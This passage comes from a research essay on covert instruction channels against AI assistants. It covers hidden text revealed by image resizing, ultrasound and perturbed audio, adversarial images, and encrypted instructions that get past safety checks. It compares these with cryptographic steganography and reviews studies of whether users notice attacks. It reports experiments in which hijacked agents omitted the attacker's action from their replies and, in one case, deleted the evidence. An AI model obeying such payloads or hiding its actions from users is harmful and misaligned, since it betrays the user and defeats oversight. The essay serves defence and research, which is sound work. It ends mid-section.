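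Dividing attack success by the share of ordinary commands completed gives a rough correction. Here are five of the 11 models:

| Model | Ordinary commands completed | Attack success | Attack success ÷ commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.10% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.10% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.50% | 0.77 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5% | 32.85% | 0.53 |
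| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 26.95% | 0.64 |

By this measure, Flash-Lite is about average. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which completed slightly more ordinary commands than Gemini 3 Pro, has the lowest ratio of all 11 models. Across the whole set, the correlation between commands completed and attack success is 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Leaving out Flash-Lite reduces it to 0.63. Models that complete more ordinary commands tend to be more vulnerable in this sample, but the sample is small, and two models that handle ordinary speech equally well can differ greatly in how often attacks on them succeed.

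The most likely explanation is that decoding an instruction and following it are separate conditions for an attack to succeed. A model that decodes speech poorly is protected by that weakness, but once it decodes speech well, its training determines whether it follows instructions from a second voice. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions tended to be less robust, most clearly when the injected audio contained an instruction, while models that scored better on a safety test were more robust against every type of attack. They tested only five models, so one unusual result could change either trend.

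Greater capability can also help models resist manipulation. *HPSU* (2025), a benchmark of speech understanding, reports that models with stronger reasoning were harder to mislead with false hints. The hints were in the written prompts, so the result may not extend to hidden sound. In Hou and colleagues' study, models with better reasoning were more robust to some attacks and less robust to others.

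A capable voice model could also learn to recognise who is speaking to whom. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for models that listen and talk at the same time, tests whether a model continues its reply when it hears background speech or a remark meant for somebody else. Developers want this ability anyway, because an assistant that responds to the television is annoying. This skill would give less protection against commands worded as though the user were addressing the assistant.

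## How does this differ from cryptographic steganography?

Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. People hid messages in ordinary-looking letters long before anyone hid one in a photo for an AI assistant, and cryptographers have developed an exact theory of the practice since the 1980s.

Doctored photos and recordings, like steganographic messages, carry words that somebody is supposed to miss. But the theory of cryptographic steganography assumes that the receiver is cooperating with the sender, and it requires much better concealment than an attacker on an assistant needs.

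### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described the problem as a story. Two accomplices are about to go into cells far apart. They want to plan an escape, but the only people who can carry their letters work for the warden. The warden will pass the letters on if he can read everything in them. He also hopes to trick one prisoner into believing a forged letter came from the other. The prisoners agree to let him read their letters, provided they can check who wrote each one. They then have to hide their plan in letters that seem harmless to him.

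The story came out of arms control. Simmons (1985) explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that in schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, the host country needed to read every message to be sure it contained only what both sides had agreed. The receiver needed to be sure the host had not forged a message.

Simmons found that such a system could leak. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key turns the output of either one back into the same report. "All quiet" becomes 4821 under the first key and 7390 under the second. The host decrypts 7390, reads "All quiet" and passes the number on. The receiver knows both encryption keys, works out that the sender used the second, and writes down a 1 instead of a 0. The host has read the whole report correctly but missed one bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

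He later found that digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message, could hide much longer messages. In the schemes he studied, a third of the transmitted bits carried the open message, a third authenticated it, and the last third was wasted. The sender could use that third for a hidden message as long as the open one.

### Why the secret should be in the key

In 1883, a century before Simmons, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it, as long as the key remains secret. Replacing a stolen key is quicker and easier than replacing an army's whole cipher system.

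The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* argues that steganography violates this principle because it depends entirely on obscurity. That is true of invisible ink and of white text on a white page, which anyone who knows the trick can find, but with Simmons's channel the host could know exactly how the scheme worked and still be unable to tell which of the two keys the sender had used.

Cryptographic steganography can work even between people who have never exchanged a secret. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) gave the first provably secure methods for doing this. As in other public-key systems, the receiver publishes one key and keeps a matching one private.

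### How well does the message have to be hidden?

A warden could do more than read the letters. He could count how often each word occurs, or how many pixels in a picture have an even value, and compare the results with ordinary letters and pictures. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how much such a warden could learn. Let C(x) be the probability of sending a particular object x when nobody is hiding anything, and S(x) its probability when somebody is. The measure is the relative entropy between the two:

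D = sum over all x of C(x) × log₂( C(x) / S(x) )

Cachin's criterion is that D must be at most ε (epsilon), a small number of bits. If D is 0, messages with hidden content have exactly the same statistics as ordinary ones, and the hiding is perfect.

Take a source of bits that behaves like a fair coin, and suppose that hiding a message in it raises the share of ones from 50 to 60 percent. For a single bit,

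D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.4) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.6) ≈ 0.161 − 0.132 = 0.029

This value of D is close to zero, so a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least 2^(−D), or 98 percent, of the hidden messages. But D adds up across independent bits, reaching about 29 bits for a message of 1,000. The guaranteed share of misses then falls to about one in 500 million, which gives the prisoners almost no protection.

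Counting the ones would expose the message. In 1,000 fair bits, the number of ones is usually within about 30 of 500, and 600 or more would occur less than once in a billion tries. If these were the lowest bits of 1,000 pixels, having 600 ones instead of 500 would raise the average brightness by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255, which no viewer would see.

Encrypting the message first would bring D down to 0 in this example, because well-encrypted data looks like coin flips. Real photographs are harder to imitate, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. According to *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025), even tiny changes can leave traces in the correlations between pixels or in the finest detail. Searching for these traces is called steganalysis, and researchers now usually train a neural network to do it.

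Cachin's definition applies even to a warden with unlimited computing power. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proposed a version for wardens who have to finish their calculations in a reasonable time. The warden examines a series of messages and guesses whether they have hidden content. The researchers define the warden's advantage as

advantage = | P(guesses "hidden" when there is a hidden message) − P(guesses "hidden" when there is none) |

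A warden who guesses "hidden" for 51 percent of the doctored messages and 50 percent of the ordinary ones has an advantage of 0.01. The system is secure if every such warden's advantage becomes negligible as the key gets longer, even when the warden chooses which messages the sender has to hide.

Hopper and colleagues proved that a simple method meets this standard. Alice and Bob, the usual names for the prisoners, share a key. The key determines a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to any letter, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, Alice writes ordinary letters until the function assigns a 1 to one, then posts that letter. This takes two drafts on average. Bob applies the same function to recover the bit. The warden sees only ordinary letters, and if he could tell that Alice had been choosing among them, he could also break the function.

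The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, exist and that Alice can produce fresh, independent drafts whenever she needs them. The researchers call the second assumption the weakest point of their methods, since a human writer may not be able to do this. The later journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's *Provably Secure Steganography*, shows that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample ordinary messages.

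The method is also slow. If each letter carries one bit, a 100-character instruction at 8 bits per character takes 800 letters. An attacker targeting an assistant can put the same instruction into one photo, because the photo does not have to pass a statistical test.

### The two problems compared

| | Cryptographic steganography | Covert instruction channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who cooperates? | The sender and the receiver | Nobody. The user uploads the carrier unknowingly, and the assistant has no arrangement with the attacker |
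| Who holds a key? | The sender and receiver share one, or the receiver has a private one | Usually nobody, because the product's ordinary software recovers the payload |
| Who is the warden? | An observer who inspects every message and may know the method | The user comes closest, but is not looking for anything. The provider can inspect more |
| What counts as hidden? | No practical test can tell the message from an ordinary one | The user does not notice the payload |
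| Must the receiver act on the message? | No, recovering it is enough | Yes |
| What happens once the method is known? | The message stays hidden as long as the key is secret | The provider can search for the payload or change the preprocessing |

A shared secret also lets the receiver reject forgeries. In one of Simmons's examples, every genuine message ends in 16 zero bits after decryption, so a forger who picks a number at random has 1 chance in 65,536 of producing an acceptable one. Bob can therefore ignore a letter that the warden made up. An assistant has no equivalent test for a sentence in a photo. It does not require a secret from the people who instruct it, so a stranger can instruct it too. The role labels on a conversation come closest to such a test, but models do not follow them reliably.

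Steganography succeeds once Bob has read the message, even if he then decides that the escape plan is foolish. An attacker, however, gains nothing if the assistant reads the payload but carries on with the user's request. Steganographic theory covers delivery, decoding and concealment, but not whether the recipient obeys the message.

Steganography theory is also written from the point of view of the people hiding the message. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the field calls the person who hides a message the defender and the analyst who searches for it the attacker. A proof that nobody can detect a message is therefore good news for the prisoners, but the same proof about a payload would be bad news for an assistant's user.

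### The attacker only has to get past the user

By Cachin's criterion, most of the carriers described so far are hardly hidden. The toy picture that turned from white to black when software shrank it had a black pixel in every 4-by-4 block. Ordinary photographs practically never contain such a grid, and a few lines of code would find it. Software can just as easily detect the lettering with a brightness of 250 on a background of 255. These carriers work because the person looking at them does not measure pixels and has no reason to suspect anything.

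The attacker also does not need to supply a decoder. The product exposes the payload during normal processing, when it resizes the photo, extracts the text from the PDF or turns the recording into vectors. In the prisoners' problem, a warden without the key can examine the letter and learn nothing about the hidden message. A provider is like a warden who has Bob's key, because it can run the same software on the same file and examine the output.

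However, the provider has to run exactly the same software as the assistant. Checking the full-size photo reveals little about the reduced copy the model receives, and a transcript from one speech model may leave out words that another model acted on. Even with the right output, the provider may not be able to tell whether the user intended an instruction, because users also photograph notes that they want the assistant to act on.

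Some altered pictures produce the attacker's reply only after a question on a particular topic, such as which stock to buy. These come closer to having a key, because a provider that doesn't know the topic would see normal answers if it tested the picture with a few ordinary questions. But the topic is a weak secret, because it has to be common enough for ordinary users to raise by chance, and so common enough for a provider to guess.

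Unlike keyed steganography, these channels give the attacker no protection once a provider decides to look for hidden instructions. A method can still work after it is published, as image scaling did against commercial products six years after researchers first described it.

### Data in the lowest bits of pixels

The best-known form of digital steganography would make a poor covert instruction channel. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* gives the standard example, in which the sender replaces the lowest two bits of each pixel. In binary, a brightness of 200 is 11001000. Changing the last two digits gives a value from 200 to 203, a difference nobody would see. A greyscale photo of 12 million pixels can hide 24 million bits, or about 3 million characters.

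An assistant does not normally read data hidden in the last binary digits of pixel values. The usual preprocessing does not collect those digits and turn them into letters, and developers train image encoders to pick out objects and visible writing. Resizing also tends to destroy the data. Four neighbouring pixels with values of 200, 201, 203 and 202 carry eight hidden bits, two in each, but the message is lost if software averages them into one pixel of about 202.

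An assistant that can run code could extract the bits if someone told it to, but that instruction would have to arrive by another route. That route would be the covert instruction channel, and the pixels would only store the message. So a message can be well hidden from people and still have no effect on an assistant, because the assistant cannot decode it either.

### Text revealed by resizing

Unlike cryptographic steganography, text that appears when an image is shrunk is easy to detect, and the assistant reads it without being asked. The method does seem to depend on a secret, because the attacker has to know how the product resizes images and how small the copy will be, and some companies don't disclose these details.

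These settings make a poor key because they are the same for every user, they rarely change, and an attacker can test guesses by uploading pictures and watching the replies. In Kerckhoffs's terms, they are part of the system rather than a key. In 2019, researchers misled image services that kept their settings secret.

In steganography, the sender and receiver keep a secret from the warden. A provider that randomly varied its resizing between uploads would instead be keeping a secret from the sender, who in this case is the attacker. The attacker could then no longer be sure which pixels would affect the resized image.

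### When a model's weights act like a key

Adversarial perturbations are the hardest case to classify. *Walking the Embedding Space* describes altered pictures and sound clips as encoding instructions that only a suitable model can decode. The model's parameters, or weights, therefore serve partly as a key.

Some steganographers use weights in this way on purpose. *Cover-separable Fixed Neural Network Steganography via Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a method in which the sender takes a neural network with fixed weights and searches for a small perturbation to a picture that makes the network output the secret message. The receiver runs the same network on the altered picture. Anyone with a copy of the network could do the same, so a later version of the method added a key to prevent unauthorised reading.

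In *FGAS* (2025), a method for hiding data in sound, Alice and Bob use a shared key to generate the starting weights of a decoder, so both can build the same network without sending it. Alice alters a recording until the decoder outputs her message. Bob subtracts the original recording from the one he receives and passes the difference, Alice's perturbation, through his copy of the decoder. A warden who knows the whole design but not the key would build a decoder with different weights.

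An attack on an assistant differs from this in two ways. The first is who has the weights, which serve as the key. Alice and Bob both have them, and the warden does not. With a closed commercial model, only the provider has the weights, so the attacker has to practise on other models.

The other difference is that an attack can work when it is built on a model similar to the target, whereas a nearly correct cryptographic key is normally useless. The captioning attack made with open image encoders worked on GPT-5 about half the time, and a cipher would be considered insecure if a wrong key worked that often. Keeping a model's weights secret makes an attack less reliable, but it does not give the kind of guarantee that a cryptographic key does.

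Researchers noticed the connection to steganography early. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) quotes a 2015 remark by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to mislead a model, are "a sort of accidental steganography". It then uses steganalysis to detect them. Tools from one field can help in the other because both involve finding small changes that a viewer would miss. Evading such a detector helps an attacker only if the provider runs one.

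### Encrypted instructions

Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, reported in August that researchers had got malicious instructions past some assistants' safety checks by encrypting them and persuading the assistant to decrypt them. Alice and Bob's key creates a secret between two parties, but this kind of encryption does not, because the assistant must have access to whatever it needs for the decryption, and so the provider does too. A check on the decrypted text would find ordinary words.

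### Is "covert channel" the right name?

The term has had a technical meaning for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, introduced it while studying how to stop a program from leaking data. A customer runs a program that somebody else wrote and gives it confidential data to work on. The customer can block the program's access to everything else, but the program may still find a way to pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

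- storage, such as a temporary file that the program writes and its owner reads
- legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services
- covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

If the bill comes to $100.37, the program could have set the 37 cents to signal one of 100 values, or between 6 and 7 bits. To use a covert channel in Lampson's sense, the program could alternate between heavy and light work while another program measured the changes in the computer's speed.

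By this definition, the photo that Nadia uploads is not a covert channel. The upload feature exists to bring information to the assistant, so it is a legitimate channel, like the bill. The direction is also different, because the photo brings an instruction in and Lampson was worried about data getting out.

Usage has since shifted, but the terms still don't fit much better. Millen explains that specialists now call both storage and timing channels covert, and call the misuse of a legitimate channel information hiding. In his account, covert channels connect two processes that are not allowed to communicate, and typically pass only a few bits at a time. Information hiding takes place between parties who may communicate, but only on approved subjects. A payload in a photo is closer to information hiding, except that the assistant is not a willing party to it.

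The current US government definition, in NIST's glossary entry *covert channel*, partly fits. It describes an "unintended or unauthorized" channel that violates a system's security policy without exceeding anyone's access rights. This describes Nadia's case fairly well, since anyone may send her a photo and the assistant has permission to edit her calendar. But the definition also requires the channel to be inside one system and to connect "two cooperating entities", while the attacker is outside the system and the assistant has not agreed to cooperate. Some older definitions come closer because they leave out cooperation and require only that a process transfer information against the security policy.

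The term "covert channel" fits better once the assistant has obeyed the payload and starts sending data out. Millen notes that exploiting a covert channel usually takes a Trojan horse, a program planted inside the system to find sensitive data and leak it to a receiver not cleared to see it. An assistant that follows a payload does the same job without anyone having to install a program. But the calendar invitation that carries Nadia's diary to the attacker is still a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. The assistant would be using a covert channel in his strict sense if it signalled the diary's contents through, say, the timing of its web requests.

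Lampson's remedy for such leaks, which he called masking, also applies well to assistants. Under masking, the customer determines everything the program sends through any outside channel. Lampson admitted that letting the customer write the bill sounds absurd, but pointed out that purchase orders work this way, since the supplier can refuse the order. An assistant can do the equivalent by showing Nadia the full invitation, with every address on it, and sending it only if she approves.

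### The confused deputy

"Covert instruction channel" describes how the instruction arrives and why the user misses it. Computer security has a better term for what goes wrong afterwards, "confused deputy". In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

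Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler was right to write its output where the customer asked, and it needed access to its home directory. But its authority came from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to keep them apart, so it used Tymshare's permission to carry out a customer's request.

Nadia's assistant makes the same mistake. She has given it permission to change her calendar, and it uses that permission to carry out a request from the person who doctored the photo, who has no such permission. Tymshare's customer both ran the compiler and misled it, whereas Nadia runs the assistant and somebody else misleads it.

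Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would get one capability for the statistics file from Tymshare and another for the output file from the customer. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one on, and naming the file would not grant access to it.

This works because a compiler's code can keep the two references separate. Since a language model can't do this, David C recommends putting the limits outside the model. One rule he likes, from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have.

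Under this rule, once Nadia's assistant opened the acquaintance's photo, it would have only the rights she would give that acquaintance. It could not send invitations, so the attack would fail, but it also could not check whether she was free in June, which was half of her question. The product would have to check the calendar in a separate step that never receives the photo, then combine the answers. That is feasible for a simple question but harder when the task depends on the untrusted material, as when someone photographs a conference programme and asks the assistant to add the talks to a calendar.

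The term "confused deputy" also has limits. It doesn't capture the concealment, because it applies equally to instructions in plain view, such as those the Fellou browser followed on a webpage. The term also implies that the deputy misuses a permission. When an altered chart makes a model describe a company's share price too favourably, the model uses no permission beyond answering the question, and the harm comes from the user trusting the answer.

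## Why does the user not notice?

A user could notice a covert instruction before giving the assistant the image, document or audio that contains it, while the assistant is working, or when they see the reply and its consequences. Researchers have carefully measured how small the changes to pictures and sounds are, but have seldom asked people whether they noticed them.

### Signals below human perception

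Some carriers exploit a perceptual gap, the difference between what a person notices in a file and what the model extracts from it. The evidence is clearest for ultrasound, while claims about perturbed photos and recordings rest mostly on calculations.

Most of these carriers leave a faint trace. A photo may look slightly grainy, a recording may echo, and near-white lettering appears if someone raises the contrast. People in the room can't hear ultrasound, but the microphone turns it into speech, so the command should be audible in the device's recording if someone can play it back.

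### What does 29 decibels show?

In place of human listeners, Chen and colleagues relied mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

ratio = 10 × log₁₀( power of the altered recording / power of the difference )

AudioHijack scored 29.3 dB on speech, 28.6 dB on other sounds and 30.1 dB on music. The score compares the power of the recording with the power of the difference, which is what remains after subtracting a reference recording from the altered one. At 29 dB, the recording has about 800 times the power of the difference. Of two standard methods that add noise directly, one scored 22 to 27 dB and the other 10 to 15 dB.

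These scores use different references. Chen and colleagues compared the noisy recordings with the originals, but they compared AudioHijack's recordings with copies of the originals that already had an ordinary room echo. Suppose the original is a click, an ordinary echo turns it into a longer sound, and the attacker adjusts that echo slightly:

| Recording | Values |
|---|---|
| Original | 100, 0, 0 |
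| With an ordinary echo | 100, 30, 10 |
| Altered by the attacker | 100, 33, 8 |

The altered recording has a power of 100² + 33² + 8² = 11,153. It differs from the echoing copy by 0, 3 and −2, so the difference has a power of 13 and the ratio is 29 dB. It differs from the original by 0, 33 and 8, so the difference has a power of 1,153 and the ratio is 10 dB. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the choice of reference matters.

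Chen and colleagues chose the echoing reference to make the comparison fair. A high score means the attack adds little beyond an ordinary echo, but it does not show whether a listener would notice the echo. This gap could matter most in a long recording with only 15 altered seconds, where the echo might start and stop partway through.

The ratio is also an average over the whole recording, so it doesn't show where the changes fall. A change that loud music would mask may be obvious in a pause. The researchers also calculated PESQ, which predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech, with a maximum of about 4.5. AudioHijack's predicted rating was 3.16, against 2.23 and 1.18 for the two noise methods.

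A user could hear the echo in an altered recording and think nothing of it, because many harmless recordings echo and users rarely have the original for comparison.

### Measuring changes to pictures

The usual cap on how far each pixel may change is a poor guide to what people see. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by 255 levels, yet the pattern looks the same. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about small shifts and rotations, and adds that some pixels, such as those along the edges of objects, matter more to people than others.

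*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study of pixel norms, the family of formulas that includes the usual caps. None of the norms matched what people perceived, and neither did several alternatives, including one based on a neural network's internal features.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported better results with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. One version had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements of altered images, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two studies tested different measures, so some network-based measures may work well and others badly.

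Even a measure that matched human judgement perfectly would not show whether a user would notice a change. The participants in the 2020 study judged pairs of images, but someone who uploads a holiday photo sees only one and is thinking about their question. They may miss a change that would be obvious in a side-by-side comparison.

### The July 2026 listener study

Liu and colleagues tested what people notice in trials of the Doubao AI Smartphone. They recruited ten men and ten women from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40, who all passed a hearing test. Each volunteer gave the phone the same harmless request while the researchers injected a malicious command. The volunteers completed ten trials with each of three kinds of attack, giving 600 judgements, in sessions held indoors and outdoors.

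The researchers describe the study as double-blind and say the volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. They do not explain how they kept the people running the sessions unaware.

The study measured awareness separately from comprehension. Volunteers counted as aware if they noticed any odd sound, and as comprehending the attack if they understood what it said. The distinction matters because someone may hear a voice in an unfamiliar dialect without realising it is giving their phone an order.

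| Kind of attack | Did volunteers notice a sound? | Did they understand it? | Did the phone obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible, such as ultrasound | Seldom | Seldom | About 60% of the time |
| Distorted, such as rapid pulses | Often | Not described | Often |
| Confusing speech, such as dialect | Sometimes | Less often than they noticed it | Often |

The study gives only the 60 percent rate as a number in its text. It shows the other rates in a chart and describes them in words.

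The results support the claim that some attacks can work on a real phone without the user hearing anything odd. But the volunteers came from the laboratory that designed the attacks, so they may have known more about them than ordinary users would. All were 40 or younger, and high-frequency hearing declines with age, so older people might notice less and teenagers more. The study used one phone and one request, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a focused test rather than a survey of the population.

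There is also no sign of trials without an attack, so we can't tell how often volunteers would have reported an odd sound when there was none. Each volunteer made 30 of the 600 judgements, so they can't be counted as 600 independent responses.

Finally, the study asked about sounds rather than consequences. A volunteer who heard nothing might still have seen the phone open the wrong app.

### The wrong version, or a file nobody opens

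Users can look carefully and still miss the payload if the product shows them something other than the model's input. Vertex AI Studio, for example, displayed the full-size image while the model received a reduced copy. The evidence for this is strong even without success rates, because anyone can compare the display with the model's input. Text hidden in an image is visible in the reduced copy if the product displays it, and white text in a PDF often appears when someone pastes the page into a plain text editor.

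Links can cause the same problem. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a payload placed in a webpage's title or description, which the assistant fetches automatically to build a preview. The user may see a normal page, or may only have mentioned its address without opening it.

Other payloads are readable but are placed where nobody looks, such as in an image file in a code repository. A user could notice them only by seeing the text itself.

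People may also accept planted material they do see. For *SusBench* (2025), researchers inserted pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers into websites and asked 29 people to complete tasks on them. Afterwards, four said they had suspected the researchers, but the other 25 had believed the material came from the websites, because it resembled what they normally see when shopping. The result suggests that a payload can escape suspicion by resembling the page around it. However, the study used sales tricks aimed at people, so it does not show that shoppers would overlook a sentence addressed to an AI.

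### A reply that answers the question

A user who gets a good answer has little reason to look further. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often a successful attack leaves a trace in the assistant's final reply. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and email, with 949 pairings of a user's request and an attacker's goal. The payloads were written text. A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attacker's action, and the researchers checked the model against human judgements.

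Four existing attacks on four models produced 2,087 successes. The published rates imply that the assistant disclosed the attacker's action in about 52 percent of them and omitted it in the rest. The reply disclosed one attack on LLaMA-3.3-70B in 92 percent of its successes, but another on Gemini-2.5-Flash in only 17 percent.

Lee and colleagues found that a reply tends to describe whatever the assistant did last. If the assistant carries out the user's request last, the reply is more likely to omit the attacker's action. They designed one attack to stay out of the reply, and it did so in about two-thirds of the cases where it succeeded.

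So a visible reply is common, at least when the attacker does not try to prevent it. But the reply comes after the action, and the user still has to read it and recognise that something is wrong. Nadia would have to notice "I've also updated your appointments" beneath the answer she wanted.

Attackers who try to hide a harmful action can get many models to leave it out of their replies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Most of the 41 scenarios required both a harmful action and a final reply that concealed it. In one scenario, the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary of urgent messages.

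The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3 percent of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Software judged whether the replies looked clean, and no users took part.

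Lan and colleagues also found that a model's reply may not show what the model did. They asked an open model with 7 billion parameters to summarise a webpage 480 times. The model sent private data to the attacker in about 89 percent of runs, and checks on the text of the reply missed 95 percent of those leaks. Because the model was small and the researchers had put the private data directly into its input, the 89 percent rate is weak evidence about current products. The finding about the replies is more useful, because a harmless summary contains no evidence of a web request.

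### How often do attacks spoil the user's task?

A high attack success rate does not mean that the user got what they asked for. *WebTrap* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews did not require the attacker's goal and the user's goal to succeed in the same run.

Attacks often disrupt the user's task in studies that have measured this effect. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compares 9,449 pairs of runs by web agents in a simulated environment. Both runs in each pair had the same task and the same random starting point, but only one contained an attack.

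| Run without an attack | Run with an attack | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 48.9% |
| Good | Bad | 29.1% |
| Bad | Bad | 16.6% |
| Bad | Good | 5.5% |

About 37 percent of the tasks that went well without an attack went badly with one. Some of that change is due to chance, as the last row shows.

Attacks that add sound over the user's speech are more likely to disrupt the user's task. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the models completed only 11.55 percent of users' commands under the ultrasound method, down from about three-quarters without an attack. Ultrasound was the hardest signal for people to hear, but it also most often left them without an answer. An attacker can more easily keep the task intact by hiding a payload in a photo, because the payload does not drown out the user's question.

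### Faults that look like ordinary mistakes

Users may not recognize a failed task as a sign of an attack, because assistants also fail for many innocent reasons. Chen and colleagues asked a model to check whether its own replies reflected an injected instruction. It caught 28 percent of attacks overall, but almost none of those that produced a refusal or a claim that the recording was empty, neither of which contains anything obviously malicious.

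Failed attacks can look just as innocent. The models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark rarely obeyed whispered commands, but they completed the user's own command in only 22.55 percent of those trials. In at least 71 percent, the model did neither. To the user, the voice assistant would have seemed to mishear them. In some of the spoiled runs in *AdvSim2Real*, the agent told the user that a website had blocked a submission, which also sounds like a routine fault.

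People often miss faults even when they are checking for them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised AI coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied greatly between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. The study did not involve attackers, but a user looking for the effects of a payload faces the same difficulty.

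The remaining sign is that the assistant repeatedly fails on one recording but handles others normally. This is a reason to suspect the file, though it may simply be a poor recording.

### Effects that come later or in another application

Some effects appear after the user has stopped paying attention. When a photo of a landmark changes the investment advice a model gives 25 exchanges later, few people would connect the two.

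Other effects appear in a different application. An email leaves a copy in the sent folder, a changed appointment lists its new guest, and a text message stays in the phone's history. These traces are often the best evidence a user will get, but they appear after the damage is done, in a place the user may have no reason to check. An assistant with enough access can also delete them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), one simulated attack made an email assistant send out private information and then delete the message.

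The evidence comes from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues tested only single requests and acknowledge that users might discover an attack later in a longer conversation. None of the researchers followed users for days to see whether or when they found the stray invitation.

### Records the user cannot see

Two kinds of record could expose an attack. One is a list of the tool calls, and the other is the model input itself.

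Dziemian and colleagues say that most agent products show some history of their tool calls. They judge these histories too long and complex for people to inspect in practice, though they did not measure this. They add that the leading providers usually do not show users the model's raw reasoning. A short history could be revealing, though. If Nadia asked about a harbour and saw an entry for changes to 14 appointments, she would not need expertise to object.

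The tool history would not show the user where the instruction came from. To find out, she would need the resized photo, extracted text or audio that reached the model, and ordinary apps rarely provide these. Trail of Bits wants all products, even command-line tools, to show previews of what the model receives.

### Do people notice a hijacked assistant?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 303 people recruited online. Each participant did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an assistant the researchers had compromised. The instructions encouraged participants to concentrate on the task. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

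| Warning shown | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

Only 2.7 percent identified the attack, apparently among those who saw just the opening notice. The low rates are surprising because several attacks had visible results, including a poor cover letter and an inflated travel price.

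The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Another table counts 85 people who noticed an attack, or 28 percent of the total, but the paper gives an overall rate of 14.1 percent elsewhere. The researchers may have counted people in one place and tasks in another. On either count, most participants did not notice an attack.

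Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals did worse than other users. With the opening notice, 6.8 percent of 69 professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6 percent of 114 others. The difference, about 5 people against 11, could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that technical expertise gave no clear protection.

### Approving without reading

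A request for approval gives the user a chance to notice a problem before the assistant acts, but many people don't read it carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they did, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information (some incidents involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper covers only reported incidents, so it can't show how often users approve harmful actions.

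Carelessness only partly explains why users don't notice. Some users in these reports faced hundreds of approval requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another route, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

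### Would more careful users be safer?

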